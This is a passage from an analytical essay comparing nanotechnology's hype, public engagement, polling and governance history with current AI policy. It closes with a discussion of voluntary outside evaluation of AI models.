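Promises can also change what counts as part of a field. Cynthia Selin, in *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), argues that a definition based only on size lacked appeal, and that speculative claims gave nanotechnology its legitimacy. Later, people redefined the term around nearer-term work so that the field could begin to deliver results. This helps explain why the American government benefited from excitement about atomic control and then dropped atomic control from the official definition.

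*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a collection of such research. Much of it consists of case studies, which can show in detail how people used promises, but not how much money the same laboratories would have received without them. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars formed in 2002, makes the strong claim in *About the network* that expectations are "fundamentally decisive" for a technology's fortunes. Neural networks are a reason to doubt this, because they succeeded after decades in which most funders expected little from them.

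### Borrowed hope

People also use their memory of earlier technologies to form new expectations. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) examines this process. A comparison could transfer hope from a successful technology, transfer fear from a controversial one, or make one course of events seem typical of all new technologies.

The best evidence that hope transfers comes from investors. The economists Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around each name change's announcement, the companies' shares rose on average about 74 percentage points more than expected from the market's movement. Companies that did little business on the internet gained as much as those that did a lot.

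The AI label may have a similar effect. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups known as AI companies and found evidence of AI in only about 60 per cent of them. It also reported that companies with the label raised 15 to 50 per cent more in a funding round than other software companies. This is weaker evidence than the dotcom study, because the AI companies may have had better products or staff.

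Sutcliffe thinks words borrowed from software have misled investors in biology by suggesting quick profits, when a new medicine takes years of trials. She offers no figures, but her explanation would fit the dotcom result, in which a word mattered more than the business behind it.

Some recent studies of hype examine artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) distinguishes ordinary hype, which usually fades quickly, from "deep hype", which concerns a distant and vaguely defined future. Nobody can easily check a promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified date, so it can attract money for much longer. Belsunces Gonçalves draws on statements by AI leaders and describes how venture capitalists stand to gain from such stories.

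Belsunces Gonçalves offers a theory about investors without measurements to support it. The theory also treats AGI promises as nearly impossible to verify, which was too strong even in 2025. Company leaders attach dates to many of their claims, which Todd was able to check, and investors can also look at the companies' revenue. The theory is more convincing about the grandest promises, such as securing humanity's long-term future, which revenue cannot confirm.

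### The hype cycle

A whole business has grown up around telling companies which promises to believe. In a 2026 book, *After Hype*, Pollock and Williams examine how people orchestrate hype in the digital economy. The best-known product of this business is the hype cycle, a curve that the consultancy Gartner uses to describe the life of a technology in five phases:

1. **Innovation trigger.** A possible breakthrough attracts publicity, often before there is a usable product.
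2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** The press reports some successes, while many other attempts fail.
3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Interest falls as products disappoint, and some producers fail.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Users learn what the technology is good for.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** The technology becomes widely adopted.

Publicity drives the curve's early rise, while better performance and wider use drive the later one. Publicity and use need not rise and fall together. Nanotechnology, for example, lost its publicity while manufacturers kept putting it into more products.

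Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the hype cycle pattern in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies. They still thought peaks, disappointments and recoveries were worth looking for, but within existing models of how technologies develop. In August 2024 *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence. Many others become widely used without a dramatic slump. Of the technologies that do slump, about six in ten never recover.

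The model probably seems more reliable than it is because people remember the recoveries. The internet survived the dotcom crash and AI its winters, but few people talk about the technologies that disappeared. The model is also very flexible, since people can call any slump a trough or any boom a peak, depending on whether they expect a recovery or a decline.

When technologies are compared, the choice of precedent can decide the conclusion. In *Narratives for Nanotech*, Chris Toumey chose recombinant DNA and cold fusion as precedents because they had attracted as much hyperbole as nanotechnology. Scientists' early alarm about recombinant DNA gave way to routine work under safety rules. Cold fusion was announced in 1989 as a source of almost limitless energy, but the claim collapsed when other laboratories couldn't reproduce the result. Toumey drew on the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski's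 idea that people tell myths about the past to justify present conditions. A funder who wants to reassure the public will prefer the story about DNA, because it ended in routine work under safety rules.

### The next GM?

In Britain, nanotechnology was most often compared to GM crops. Officials still remembered the dispute over GM crops in the late 1990s, and many feared that nanotechnology would be "the next GM". In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering called for a public debate before opinions hardened. Several organisations tried this "upstream engagement", consulting the public while research was still at an early stage.

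One such project, at Lancaster University and the think tank Demos, began by asking ten people who had been prominent in the GM debate what they would have done differently. *From Bio to Nano*, by Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues, describes the interviews. (Grove-White had warned at Greenpeace's 2002 debate of a backlash.) The former chair of the committee that assessed GM releases recalled that it was easy to approve one crop at a time. Growing insect-resistant oilseed rape on a few fields would have little effect on insects or the birds that ate them. The effect could be enormous if every farmer grew such crops, but the committee had no way of assessing the combined effect of its decisions.

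People also worried about corporate control of food, losing the choice to avoid GM products, and whether GM crops were natural. Official assessments did not cover these concerns, so people argued about safety instead. This account fits Parr's idea that a technology's "social constitution" matters as well as its physical risks. It is also more specific than the prediction that one controversy will follow another.

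The researchers doubted that GM and nanotechnology were very similar. GM is a particular type of application, while "nanotechnology" covers many products and processes. Campaigners would therefore find it harder to organize a boycott of nanotechnology, whose products are as different as tennis rackets and cancer drugs, than of GM tomatoes.

### The focus groups

*Governing at the Nanoscale* (Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon, 2006) reports on five discussion groups held in London and Manchester. They were the third phase of the Lancaster and Demos project, after interviews with opinion formers and fieldwork in nanoscience laboratories. Participants were active in community or political issues but had no previous involvement with nanotechnology. One group was made up of professional men, another of professional women and a third of mothers with school-age children. The other two were mixed groups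 with an interest in politics or technology.

Each group met twice, a week apart. At the first meeting, participants saw a golf ball, an anti-wrinkle cream and a stain-resistant shirt made with nanotechnology. They then discussed a mainstream vision of steady economic gains, a utopian vision of radical change and a sceptical one that stressed the risks. During the week they talked to friends, looked up information and kept a journal. The second meeting covered privacy, human enhancement and "meddling with nature".

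Most participants knew little about nanotechnology at first. They were surprised by how much governments and companies were spending, then enthusiastic about medical uses, and finally uneasy. In the mothers' group, women who had liked the sound of the face cream came back a week later determined not to use it. Several people brought up GM food as a reason to slow down. When a moderator asked the professional men how controversial nanotechnology would become, one answered, "Far more than genetic modification."

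The utopian vision got the most negative response. People in every group found its promises of radically improved human abilities dangerous or arrogant. This is a problem for anyone who expects grand promises to win over the public, as the NBIC report seems to, because promises that attract funders may also frighten voters.

Kearnes and colleagues concluded that nanotechnology had considerable but still latent potential for controversy. They aimed to find issues that might cause trouble if a debate developed, so they did not claim to have a representative sample. The groups are therefore good evidence of what people worry about when they spend a week thinking about nanotechnology, but they do not reliably show whether many people would ever give it that much thought.

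### The backlash that never came

Academics anticipated a public outcry over nanotechnology, but it never happened, and general awareness of the technology stayed low. Brigitte Nerlich, who had followed nanotechnology's public image since about 2003, describes this in Making Science Public's *Anticipating public reactions to emerging sciences and technologies*.

Two events could have started a national movement against nanotechnology like the one against GM crops, but neither did. In March 2006 about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano. The scare made international news, but it faded after German officials found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. In France, protesters disrupted a series of official debates on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010, forcing the organisers to cancel some meetings. The protesters thought the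 debates were a way of winning acceptance for decisions already made, which is what Parr had feared in 2003.

Nerlich leaves open whether nanotechnology escaped controversy because of public engagement or in spite of it. Engagement is unlikely to have worked by reassuring people directly, because it reached only a tiny part of the population and the Lancaster and Demos participants became more sceptical as they learned more. Only 29 per cent of people in a 2004 British survey for the Royal Society said they had heard of nanotechnology. Engagement may have helped indirectly, by encouraging officials to fund safety research and take the risks of nanoparticles seriously. Nanotechnology might also have avoided controversy without any engagement, because its products gave buyers an obvious benefit and no single company came to represent it as Monsanto did GM crops.

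The fear of another GM dispute is much easier to find among institutions. In another paper, Jones, the physicist who writes Soft Machines, describes nanotechnology as a "socio-political project" rather than a new scientific field. Officials who wanted the project to succeed had reason to worry about public opposition before the public had formed an opinion. Some scientists were more relaxed. An Oxford researcher told Kearnes and colleagues that if "nanotechnology" became a bad word, researchers could call it something else.

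### Companies that dropped the word

Sutcliffe reports that many companies first used "nano" to sell products, then removed it from packaging and websites for fear of a backlash. She calls this "nanophobia phobia". The fear had little basis in public consultations, where people generally supported technology if it had a worthwhile purpose and didn't create more problems than it solved. A consultation for a German government commission found most of the aversion among experts and academics.

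When asked why the word had disappeared, German consumers supposed that the nanotechnology hadn't worked, had never been in the product or belonged to the future. They did not suspect that companies were hiding an ingredient. A comparison with GM crops had changed how companies behaved, which left the public with less information. This may partly explain why there was no backlash, since people can't object to an ingredient they don't know about.

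European law has required cosmetics makers to mark nanomaterials in their ingredient lists since 2013. According to Sutcliffe, this apparently had no effect on sales. But the marking is only the word "nano" in brackets after an ingredient's name, and many shoppers probably never read it, so steady sales don't prove that they would accept the ingredient if they noticed it.

### What people told pollsters

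Opinion polls also give little sign that fear of GM crops spread to nanotechnology. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular survey, 20 per cent of Europeans expected biotechnology and genetic engineering to make their way of life worse over the next 20 years, but only 10 per cent expected this of nanotechnology.

The series has also covered AI and robots, though not always with the same question:

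| Eurobarometer survey | Subject | Question | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Nanotechnology | Effect on way of life over 20 years | 29% |
| 2010 | Nanotechnology | Effect on way of life over 20 years | 41% |
| 2012 | Robots | General view, from very positive to very negative | 70% |
| 2014 | Robots | General view, from very positive to very negative | 64% |
| 2017 | Robots and AI | General view, from very positive to very negative | 61% |
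| 2021 | AI | Effect on way of life over 20 years | 61% |

Nanotechnology's low scores mostly reflect a lack of opinions. In 2002, 53 per cent of people answered "don't know", and 40 per cent still did in 2010. Among those who gave an opinion, the positive share rose only from 62 to 68 per cent. The European Union gained twelve members between the two surveys, so some of the change may come from surveying different countries.

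In 2017 the pollsters added "and artificial intelligence" to their question about robots, so people had to give one opinion of both. Positive answers fell by 3 percentage points, but they had already fallen by 6 points between 2012 and 2014, when the wording stayed the same. The 2017 drop is therefore no evidence that adding AI made people more negative. In a survey the Commission published in February 2025, which also asked about the two together, more than 60 per cent of Europeans had a positive view of robots and AI at work, and 84 per cent thought AI needed careful management. When a question combines the two, nobody can tell whether people were thinking of a factory arm or a chatbot.

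Americans were also optimistic about nanotechnology without knowing much about it. In 2004 Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie published the first representative national telephone survey on the subject, with 1,536 respondents. About 40 per cent expected the benefits to outweigh the risks, 22 per cent expected the reverse and 38 per cent expected them to be about equal. People most wanted better ways to detect and treat disease. The risk they most wanted to avoid was losing privacy to tiny surveillance devices, which seems closer to Arnall's worries about AI than to those about nanoparticles. Most respondents had little trust in business leaders to protect them.

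Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 surveys in 2009 and found that people who saw greater benefits in nanotechnology outnumbered those who saw greater risks by three to one. But about 44 per cent were unsure, so opinion could still change a great deal. Kearnes and colleagues raised the more basic objection that if most people have no view of nanotechnology, asking about its risks and benefits may create the attitude the survey is supposed to measure.

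AI is different because people now use it and have opinions about it. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In an earlier Pew study, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Comparing AI with nanotechnology can't explain this concern, since few people have strong feelings about nanotechnology.

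Stories about robots may have affected public expectations of AI long before pollsters asked about the two together. In 2018 Nerlich noted that AI, unlike synthetic biology, was connected to a long tradition of such stories, and that the gap between enthusiasm and fear was already widening. She suggested studying the stories before trying to engage the public.

### Experiments with information and words

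Surveys can't show whether a comparison changes anyone's mind, because people who hear different comparisons also differ in other ways. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning the comparison each person reads.

In 2009 Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the hope that people would become more favourable to nanotechnology as they learned more about it. Most of the more than 1,500 Americans in their sample had heard little or nothing about the subject. Some participants received only a brief definition, while others also read balanced information on possible benefits and risks. Among those given only the definition, people with different values gave similar answers, and about 61 per cent expected more benefit than risk. Among those who also read the information, the figure was about 86 per cent for people who favoured free markets and respect for authority, and about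 23 per cent for those who favoured equality and collective action.

The same paragraphs therefore moved the groups in opposite directions. Earlier surveys had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, but Kahan and colleagues thought this was because people who already liked technology were more likely to read about it. Their result also makes it harder to predict the effect of a comparison with GM crops. An environmental campaigner may take the comparison as a warning, while someone who thinks activists ruined a good technology may take it as a reason to defend nanotechnology. The experiment measured opinions straight after reading, though, and most Americans never had a public argument about nanotechnology that might have kept them divided.

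Experiments show that single words and metaphors can affect how people see AI. In 2020 Pranav Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people work with what they believed was an AI assistant, but a human was writing the replies. The researchers likened the assistant to different kinds of people, such as a toddler or an experienced butler. Participants rated it more highly when the metaphor suggested low competence, even though it performed equally well under every metaphor. In a separate study, people were more eager to try an assistant when its metaphor suggested high competence.

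This fits the sociologists' account of promises well. An impressive comparison attracts people, then sets a standard that is hard for the product to meet. But the participants were judging a service they had just used, so the result may not apply to a technology people have only read about.

In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, Markus Langer and colleagues found that whether an automated decision system was called "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm" or a "computer program" affected how complex people thought it was and, in some uses, how much they trusted it. Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 of Americans' own metaphors for AI over a year, and reported in 2025 that people increasingly described it as warm and humanlike.

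Another experiment bears on Nordmann's claim that ethical concern is a scarce resource. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three studies. Headlines about a possible catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but didn't reduce their worry about immediate harms such as bias. The two concerns did not compete, at least among the members of the public surveyed. Officials could still face Nordmann's trade-off, because their time and budgets are limited. They also have to choose between claims that, as CFG's *Beyond the AI hype* puts it, range from "revolutionary breakthrough to overhyped disappointment".

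### Testing the effect of grouping

One experiment comes close to testing whether people judge technologies differently when they appear together. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whether AI, robots or both required careful management, choosing at random which version each person read. Overall, 82 per cent agreed. But when nearly everyone agrees with a statement, a change of wording can make little difference. The survey also did not ask about nanotechnology in this way.

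A fuller test would give three groups the same facts about nanotechnology, AI and robotics. The first group would read a separate article on each technology, in random order, with nothing to connect them. The second would read one article that presents all three as a single wave of converging technologies. The third would read the separate articles with an added sentence comparing nanotechnology to GM crops. Everyone would then rate the benefits and risks of each technology, say how sure they were, and answer again a month later.

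If grouping the technologies transfers fear or hope from one to another, people who read the combined article should rate nanotechnology more like AI than people who read the separate ones. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change from 50 to 55 per cent, researchers would need about 1,600 people for each version, or 4,800 in all. They would also need separate samples of investors and officials, whom they should ask to divide a budget among the technologies. Companies took "nano" off their labels because of what they thought the public feared, so researchers should also ask the investors and officials to guess how the public answered.

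## Do the lessons of nanotechnology apply to AI?

Comparisons influence policy as well as opinion. Fear that nanotechnology would become the next GM helped persuade governments to pay for public consultations and safety research. Some scholars now want governments to treat AI as the next nanotechnology.

### The case for learning from nanotechnology

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley argued that the lessons of nanotechnology apply to AI in a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, which they summarised in The Conversation. Both technologies, they write, brought promises of an industrial revolution, fears for jobs, a scenario in which everyone dies, and many everyday risks. They argue that officials, companies, campaigners and social scientists began working together early on the risks of nanotechnology, and that the resulting partnerships and standards allowed the field to thrive. On AI,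 by contrast, the White House had mostly consulted company heads, and Senate committees had mostly heard from technical experts.

Maynard and Dudley think this is a mistake, because people who can't follow the details of a technology can often understand its implications. This seems right. A nurse who doesn't know how a neural network learns can still see what happens when software decides how many nurses a ward needs.

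Their account of nanotechnology's success calls for more caution, because Maynard is assessing his own work. He co-chaired the US government's working group on nanotechnology's environmental and health effects, which also makes him well informed.

Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, looked beyond nanotechnology. They examined 49 AI policy documents published in Europe and the United States between 2016 and 2018, then drew six lessons from research on other emerging technologies:

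- Governments should share decisions with companies and civil society, in a balanced and open way.
- The state should do more than correct market failures. It can also reduce harm, help the public take part and settle disputes between interests.
- Policy should aim at social problems as well as economic growth.
- Countries should cooperate on research instead of treating it as a race.
- AI ethics should build on computing ethics rather than medical ethics.
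- Developers should practise "responsible innovation", which means anticipating effects, including outsiders, questioning their own assumptions and changing course when necessary.

The fifth lesson is the least familiar. Medical ethicists assume that research has a good purpose, such as curing a disease, and concentrate on protecting patients, but nobody can assume that every AI product has a good purpose. Ulnicane and colleagues worked at a university centre for computing and social responsibility, so they were recommending their own field, but their argument is good.

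The lessons come mainly from scholars' recommendations, and Ulnicane and colleagues offer little evidence that those recommendations worked. They justify applying the lessons to AI by pointing to the five attributes of an emerging technology that Rotolo and colleagues identified. Electric cars also have those attributes, but that would not justify governing a chatbot like a car.

### What nanotechnology's institutions did

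The 2003 US law that gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative its legal basis also funded public discussion and research on public attitudes. The National Science Foundation funded two university centres on nanotechnology and society, built social questions into some of its engineering centres and supported a network for informal science education. With the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), it also funded centres at Duke University and the University of California, Los Angeles, to study what nanomaterials do in the environment.

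*Settling into the midstream?* (Bosso, 2016) reviews nearly 90 papers on governing nanotechnology. Bosso finds it hard to imagine that a varied network of experts on nanotechnology's social effects, independent of both industry and government, would exist without federal money for social research specifically on nanotechnology. That funding had largely ended by 2016, but the network has continued.

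Federal spending on environmental, health and safety studies also rose, from $34.8 million in 2005 to $91.6 million in 2010. Officials called this a tripling, though it was closer to 2.6 times. By 2010 these studies made up about 5 per cent of federal nanotechnology research. Vicki Colvin's far lower estimate for 2003 counted only research on environmental impact, so it isn't directly comparable with these figures.

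Voluntary rules achieved much less. In 2008 the European Commission recommended a code of conduct for nanotechnology research. *Too Enabling to Fail* (Surber, 2025), a doctoral thesis on nanotechnology safety and innovation in Europe, cites a study in which scientists showed little awareness of the code.

The EPA's voluntary programme of 2008 and 2009, which asked companies to report which nanomaterials they made and what they knew about the risks, also had little success. Only 29 companies or associations had sent information by December 2008, and the EPA estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market were missing from the reports. Surber writes that companies usually ignore such schemes because they cost money, because they have never heard of them, or because they don't want to reveal confidential data. France made yearly reports compulsory in 2013, and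 the EPA required a one-off report in 2017.

One unofficial measure had more commercial influence. ChemSec, a Swedish environmental organisation, publishes a list of chemicals that it expects the European Union to restrict, and it added carbon nanotubes in 2019. The list has no legal standing, but the people Surber interviewed, including companies' chemicals managers, valued it as an early warning. A company that trusts the list may replace a substance years before the law requires it to. Unlike the Commission's code, the list named a particular material, so companies could act on it. Some scientists objected to the listing and wanted researchers to design safer nanotubes instead.

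### Did engagement prevent a backlash?

Maynard and Dudley's case depends on the claim that broad involvement kept nanotechnology out of serious trouble. The public backlash that experts expected never came, but that doesn't show engagement prevented it.

An episode Bosso describes suggests that the public was not very interested. In March 2010 the reporter Andrew Schneider published a series for AOL News alleging that nanoparticles could cause disease and death, that untested "nano-foods" were on their way and that the government was doing little about it. If engagement had been keeping a worried public calm, the series should have caused some alarm. Officials quickly wrote a rebuttal, but hardly anyone else took notice. Consultations could have reassured few readers, because so few people had attended one.

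Surber attributes the lack of organised opposition partly to the vague label, which gave opponents no definite target. On this account, the breadth that helped scientists raise money also protected them from protest. This is plausible, but the label's effect is hard to separate from those of other possible causes, such as the lack of any major accident.

The violence that did occur also counts against a strong version of the claim. Maynard and Dudley mention a bombing campaign against nanotechnology researchers. The best-known attack injured two professors at a Mexican university in August 2011, after a decade of engagement elsewhere. Citizens' juries and other forms of engagement would not have stopped a few extremists, so the attack can't support the case for engagement.

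It is easier to show that the fear of a backlash affected institutions. Bosso found that early papers repeatedly cited GM food as the mistake to avoid, and that the 2003 law reflected this worry. So the fear probably led to some of the safety research, which was worth having whether or not the public would have protested. Maynard and Dudley go further and credit the partnerships with laying the foundation for today's nanotechnology. But chipmakers had strong commercial reasons to shrink transistors anyway, and medicines regulators assessed mRNA vaccines under existing rules.

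Engagement can also refine a product without anyone questioning it. In February 2020 Surber attended a winter school in Barcelona run by GoNano, a European project on developing nanotechnology together with the public. Students practised on their own examples, and Surber's group worked on a water filter made of nanofibres. They discussed it from the viewpoint of each discipline, ranked what a future customer might want and built a model. They ended up replacing the nanofibres with carbon nanotubes, which would work better, although Surber had expressed concern about the material. This was only a student exercise with no real customers, but a group whose task is to improve a filter has little reason to ask whether it should use a more worrying material.

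### Why AI may be too different

Some policymakers reject such comparisons altogether. A 2016 study for the European Parliament, which Ulnicane and colleagues quote, said AI would break so sharply with the past that not even the arrival of the internet could serve as a starting point for thinking about it. In a 2018 report for the French government, the mathematician Cédric Villani said AI was different because it would affect every part of society.

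Nanotechnology's promoters once talked the same way. Bosso thinks that calling nanotechnology unique was essential for winning research money but useless for governing it. If a technology is like nothing before it, governments can only wait and see or forbid it until someone proves it safe. Most scholars therefore turned to familiar questions, such as whether a material would harm the workers who handled it. Similarly, a court doesn't need a theory of machine intelligence to decide whether hiring software discriminates against women.

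More specific differences are harder to dismiss. Public agencies paid for much of the early work on nanotechnology, so they could make social research part of the programme. Private companies pay for most AI development, so a government can't attach conditions to most of the funding and would have to use the law, or its power as a customer, instead.

AI development is also concentrated in a few firms. In 2017 an EU advisory committee said that the "big five" technology companies controlled the vast majority of it. This could make AI easier to supervise than nanotechnology, because inspectors would have five companies to visit rather than thousands of makers of powders and coatings. But large companies can also dominate consultations meant to include everyone. Ulnicane and colleagues warn that business interests are usually better organised and funded than the public. They cite the philosopher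 Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the EU's expert group on AI and accused it of "ethics washing".

The policy documents also contained a double standard. Writers who discussed regulation warned that it might stifle innovation and that nobody could define AI clearly enough to regulate it. They hardly ever raised these objections to codes of ethics, although a vague definition is a problem for a code too. One review found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. The European Union passed a binding AI Act in 2024, but nanotechnology's experience with voluntary codes was a good reason to doubt the guidelines sooner.

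Another difference is that people use AI directly and know that they are using it. Nanotechnology's focus groups had to base their opinions on a golf ball and a face cream. A student or an office worker can now describe how a chatbot has affected their own work. This evidence is better, but it comes too late for upstream engagement on today's chatbots.

General-purpose AI is also harder to fit into existing law than nanotechnology. Bosso expected "nano" to disappear as a subject of regulation, because a nanoscale drug would be regulated as a drug and a nanoscale pesticide as a pesticide. The same chatbot can give medical advice, write advertisements and look for security flaws, so no single agency is the obvious one to regulate it.

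### Could AI survive a broken promise?

The Substack essay *How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor* draws a different lesson from the comparison. Its writer studied nanotechnology in India and at first agreed with Drexler about assemblers, but reluctantly came to agree with Smalley. The writer finished a doctorate in nanoscale science in 2024 and wrote the essay afterwards, when AI had replaced nanotechnology as the technology of the future.

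By "metaphor" the essay means the picture that sells a technology to the public. For nanotechnology this was the tiny machine that places atoms one by one. In 1989 two IBM researchers seemed to bring it to life by spelling out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms, which took 22 hours at 4 degrees above absolute zero. The successful products came from chemistry instead. Quantum dots, for example, are crystals a few nanometres wide whose colour depends on their size, and manufacturers put them in television screens. The essay gives three reasons why the field survived when its picture turned out to be wrong, and applies them to AI as tests:

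| Test | Nanotechnology | AI, according to the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Can the science outlive its image? | Yes, because chemistry never needed the tiny machines | Doubtful, because the conversation that impresses people is also the product |
| Can it drop its name? | Yes, it became "QLED" televisions and mRNA vaccines | Doubtful, because the name itself contains the promise of a thinking machine |
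| Can its funders wait? | Yes, the US government spent about $45 billion over 25 years | Less so, because most of the money is private and there is far more of it |

Universities dropped the name too. The essayist's old nanotechnology department in India now teaches metallurgy and materials engineering.

The funding test is the most useful of the three. A public agency can support a field for decades without a profit, but investors can sell quickly if they lose confidence. According to the essay, though, the largest technology companies have other income and could keep going longer than start-ups.

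Planners and companies avoided the term "AI" for years after the field's earlier disappointments, which the verdict on AI's name does not account for. The field survived those broken promises under other names and could probably do so again, though today's companies have staked more on the term.

A bigger limitation is that all three tests cover what happens if a technology disappoints. Arnall's forecasts about AI failed because AI achieved more than expected. If AI continues to improve, governments will need to know how to respond when companies deliver what they promised. Nanotechnology offers little experience of that, because nobody ever built an assembler.

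### Other precedents

Nanotechnology is one of many precedents suggested for AI, and not the most popular. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but not with nanotechnology. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people were already proposing to copy how governments or scientists had managed them.

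Vermeer asks which features of a technology made a form of control work. Inspectors could enforce limits on nuclear weapons partly because fissile material is physical, scarce and trackable. American export controls failed to stop the spread of encryption, which is mostly mathematics and software. AI resembles both, because companies need large numbers of advanced chips to train a leading model, but anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it. Vermeer therefore suggests different precedents for different kinds of AI, depending on how dangerous they are and how much equipment they need.

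Genetic engineering shows that limits on research can work once and later fail. In the 1970s scientists agreed to halt certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and laboratories everywhere observed the pause. About 140 people, including lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and agreed on rules for resuming. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, violating his country's regulations. Other researchers had known about it and had not stopped him. Vermeer attributes the earlier success largely to a small community that agreed about the risks, and he finds no such agreement about AI. Anyone who cites Asilomar as a model for an AI pause therefore has to explain what would replace that community.

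Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Critics object that AI is software with thousands of uses, while a nuclear weapon is a physical object with one. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies are very different. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, and warn against mistakes. For example, the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that locks in one country's lead may fail in the same way. The comparison can also make bold proposals respectable, since great powers once seriously discussed giving up nuclear weapons.

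These uses are valid, but they support different conclusions. A precedent that suggests an idea shows only that people once considered it, not that it would work. Warnings need as much evidence as recommendations do. Historians can't test whether a fairer plan would have succeeded in 1946, and growing hostility between the two powers might have defeated that plan too. Hatz acknowledges this problem of learning from a single case. Nanotechnology is also a single case, and the absence of a backlash is even harder to explain than a failed treaty because there are no negotiations to study.

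### When a lesson carries over

A measure that worked for one technology is worth copying in another if it meets four conditions:

1. There is evidence that the measure made a difference the first time, and a reasonable explanation of how.
2. Whatever made it work, or fail, is also present in the new case.
3. Someone in the new case has the means to carry it out, such as grant money, legal powers or a physical object to inspect.
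4. It isn't too late.

A general resemblance between the technologies is not on the list. Carbon nanotubes resemble asbestos in very few ways, but their shape and durability are enough to justify a dust mask. Nanotechnology's main lessons do unequally well:

| Lesson from nanotechnology | Did it make a difference there? | Does it carry over to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the public before opinions form | Unclear | Too late for chatbots, possible for uses still in development |
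| Build safety and social research into public programmes | Yes, it produced research and a network of experts | Only where the government pays |
| Don't rely on companies to report risks voluntarily | Yes, the EPA's programme missed most materials | Yes, if companies have the same reasons to hold back |
| Start with familiar harms and existing laws | Partly, though American chemicals law was slow and weak | Yes for particular uses, less so for general-purpose models |

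The third lesson has the best evidence behind it, and it bears on how outsiders test AI models today.

### Outside evaluators

AI companies already let some outsiders examine their models. The evaluation organisation METR, for example, has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

This testing has depended largely on the companies' consent, as the EPA's programme did, but not all the reasons for that programme's failure apply. AI companies can easily afford a few outside testers and already know of the idea. Evaluators can also test a model themselves, whereas the EPA had to wait for companies to fill in a form. The reason that applies most directly is confidentiality. American chemicals law let companies decide which data to claim as trade secrets, and the EPA had to examine the claims one by one. How much the public learns from METR will likewise depend on how much the companies let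 it publish.

Companies that stay out of voluntary schemes are a further problem. Bosso lists these free riders as the main difficulty with such schemes and thinks the schemes work best under the threat of regulation. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, promised the White House that independent experts would do some of the testing of their models before release. The commitments covered only the companies that made them and set no penalty for breaking them.

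Bank examination is a stronger model. Government examiners work inside large banks, the law requires the banks to admit them, and a regulator can act on what they find. METR has no such power, so by the third condition the model applies to AI only if a law grants such power. METR does publish many of its findings, which is an advantage over bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally secret.

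Maynard and Dudley might object that evaluators are just more experts talking to experts. Relying on experts is reasonable for measuring what a model can do. Parr saw no need for a citizens' jury on whether a particle was toxic, and a jury would be no more useful for finding out whether a model can break into a power station. But someone also has to decide how dangerous a result must be before a company holds back a model that many people would find useful. A jury could help with that decision, which can't be settled by testing the model.
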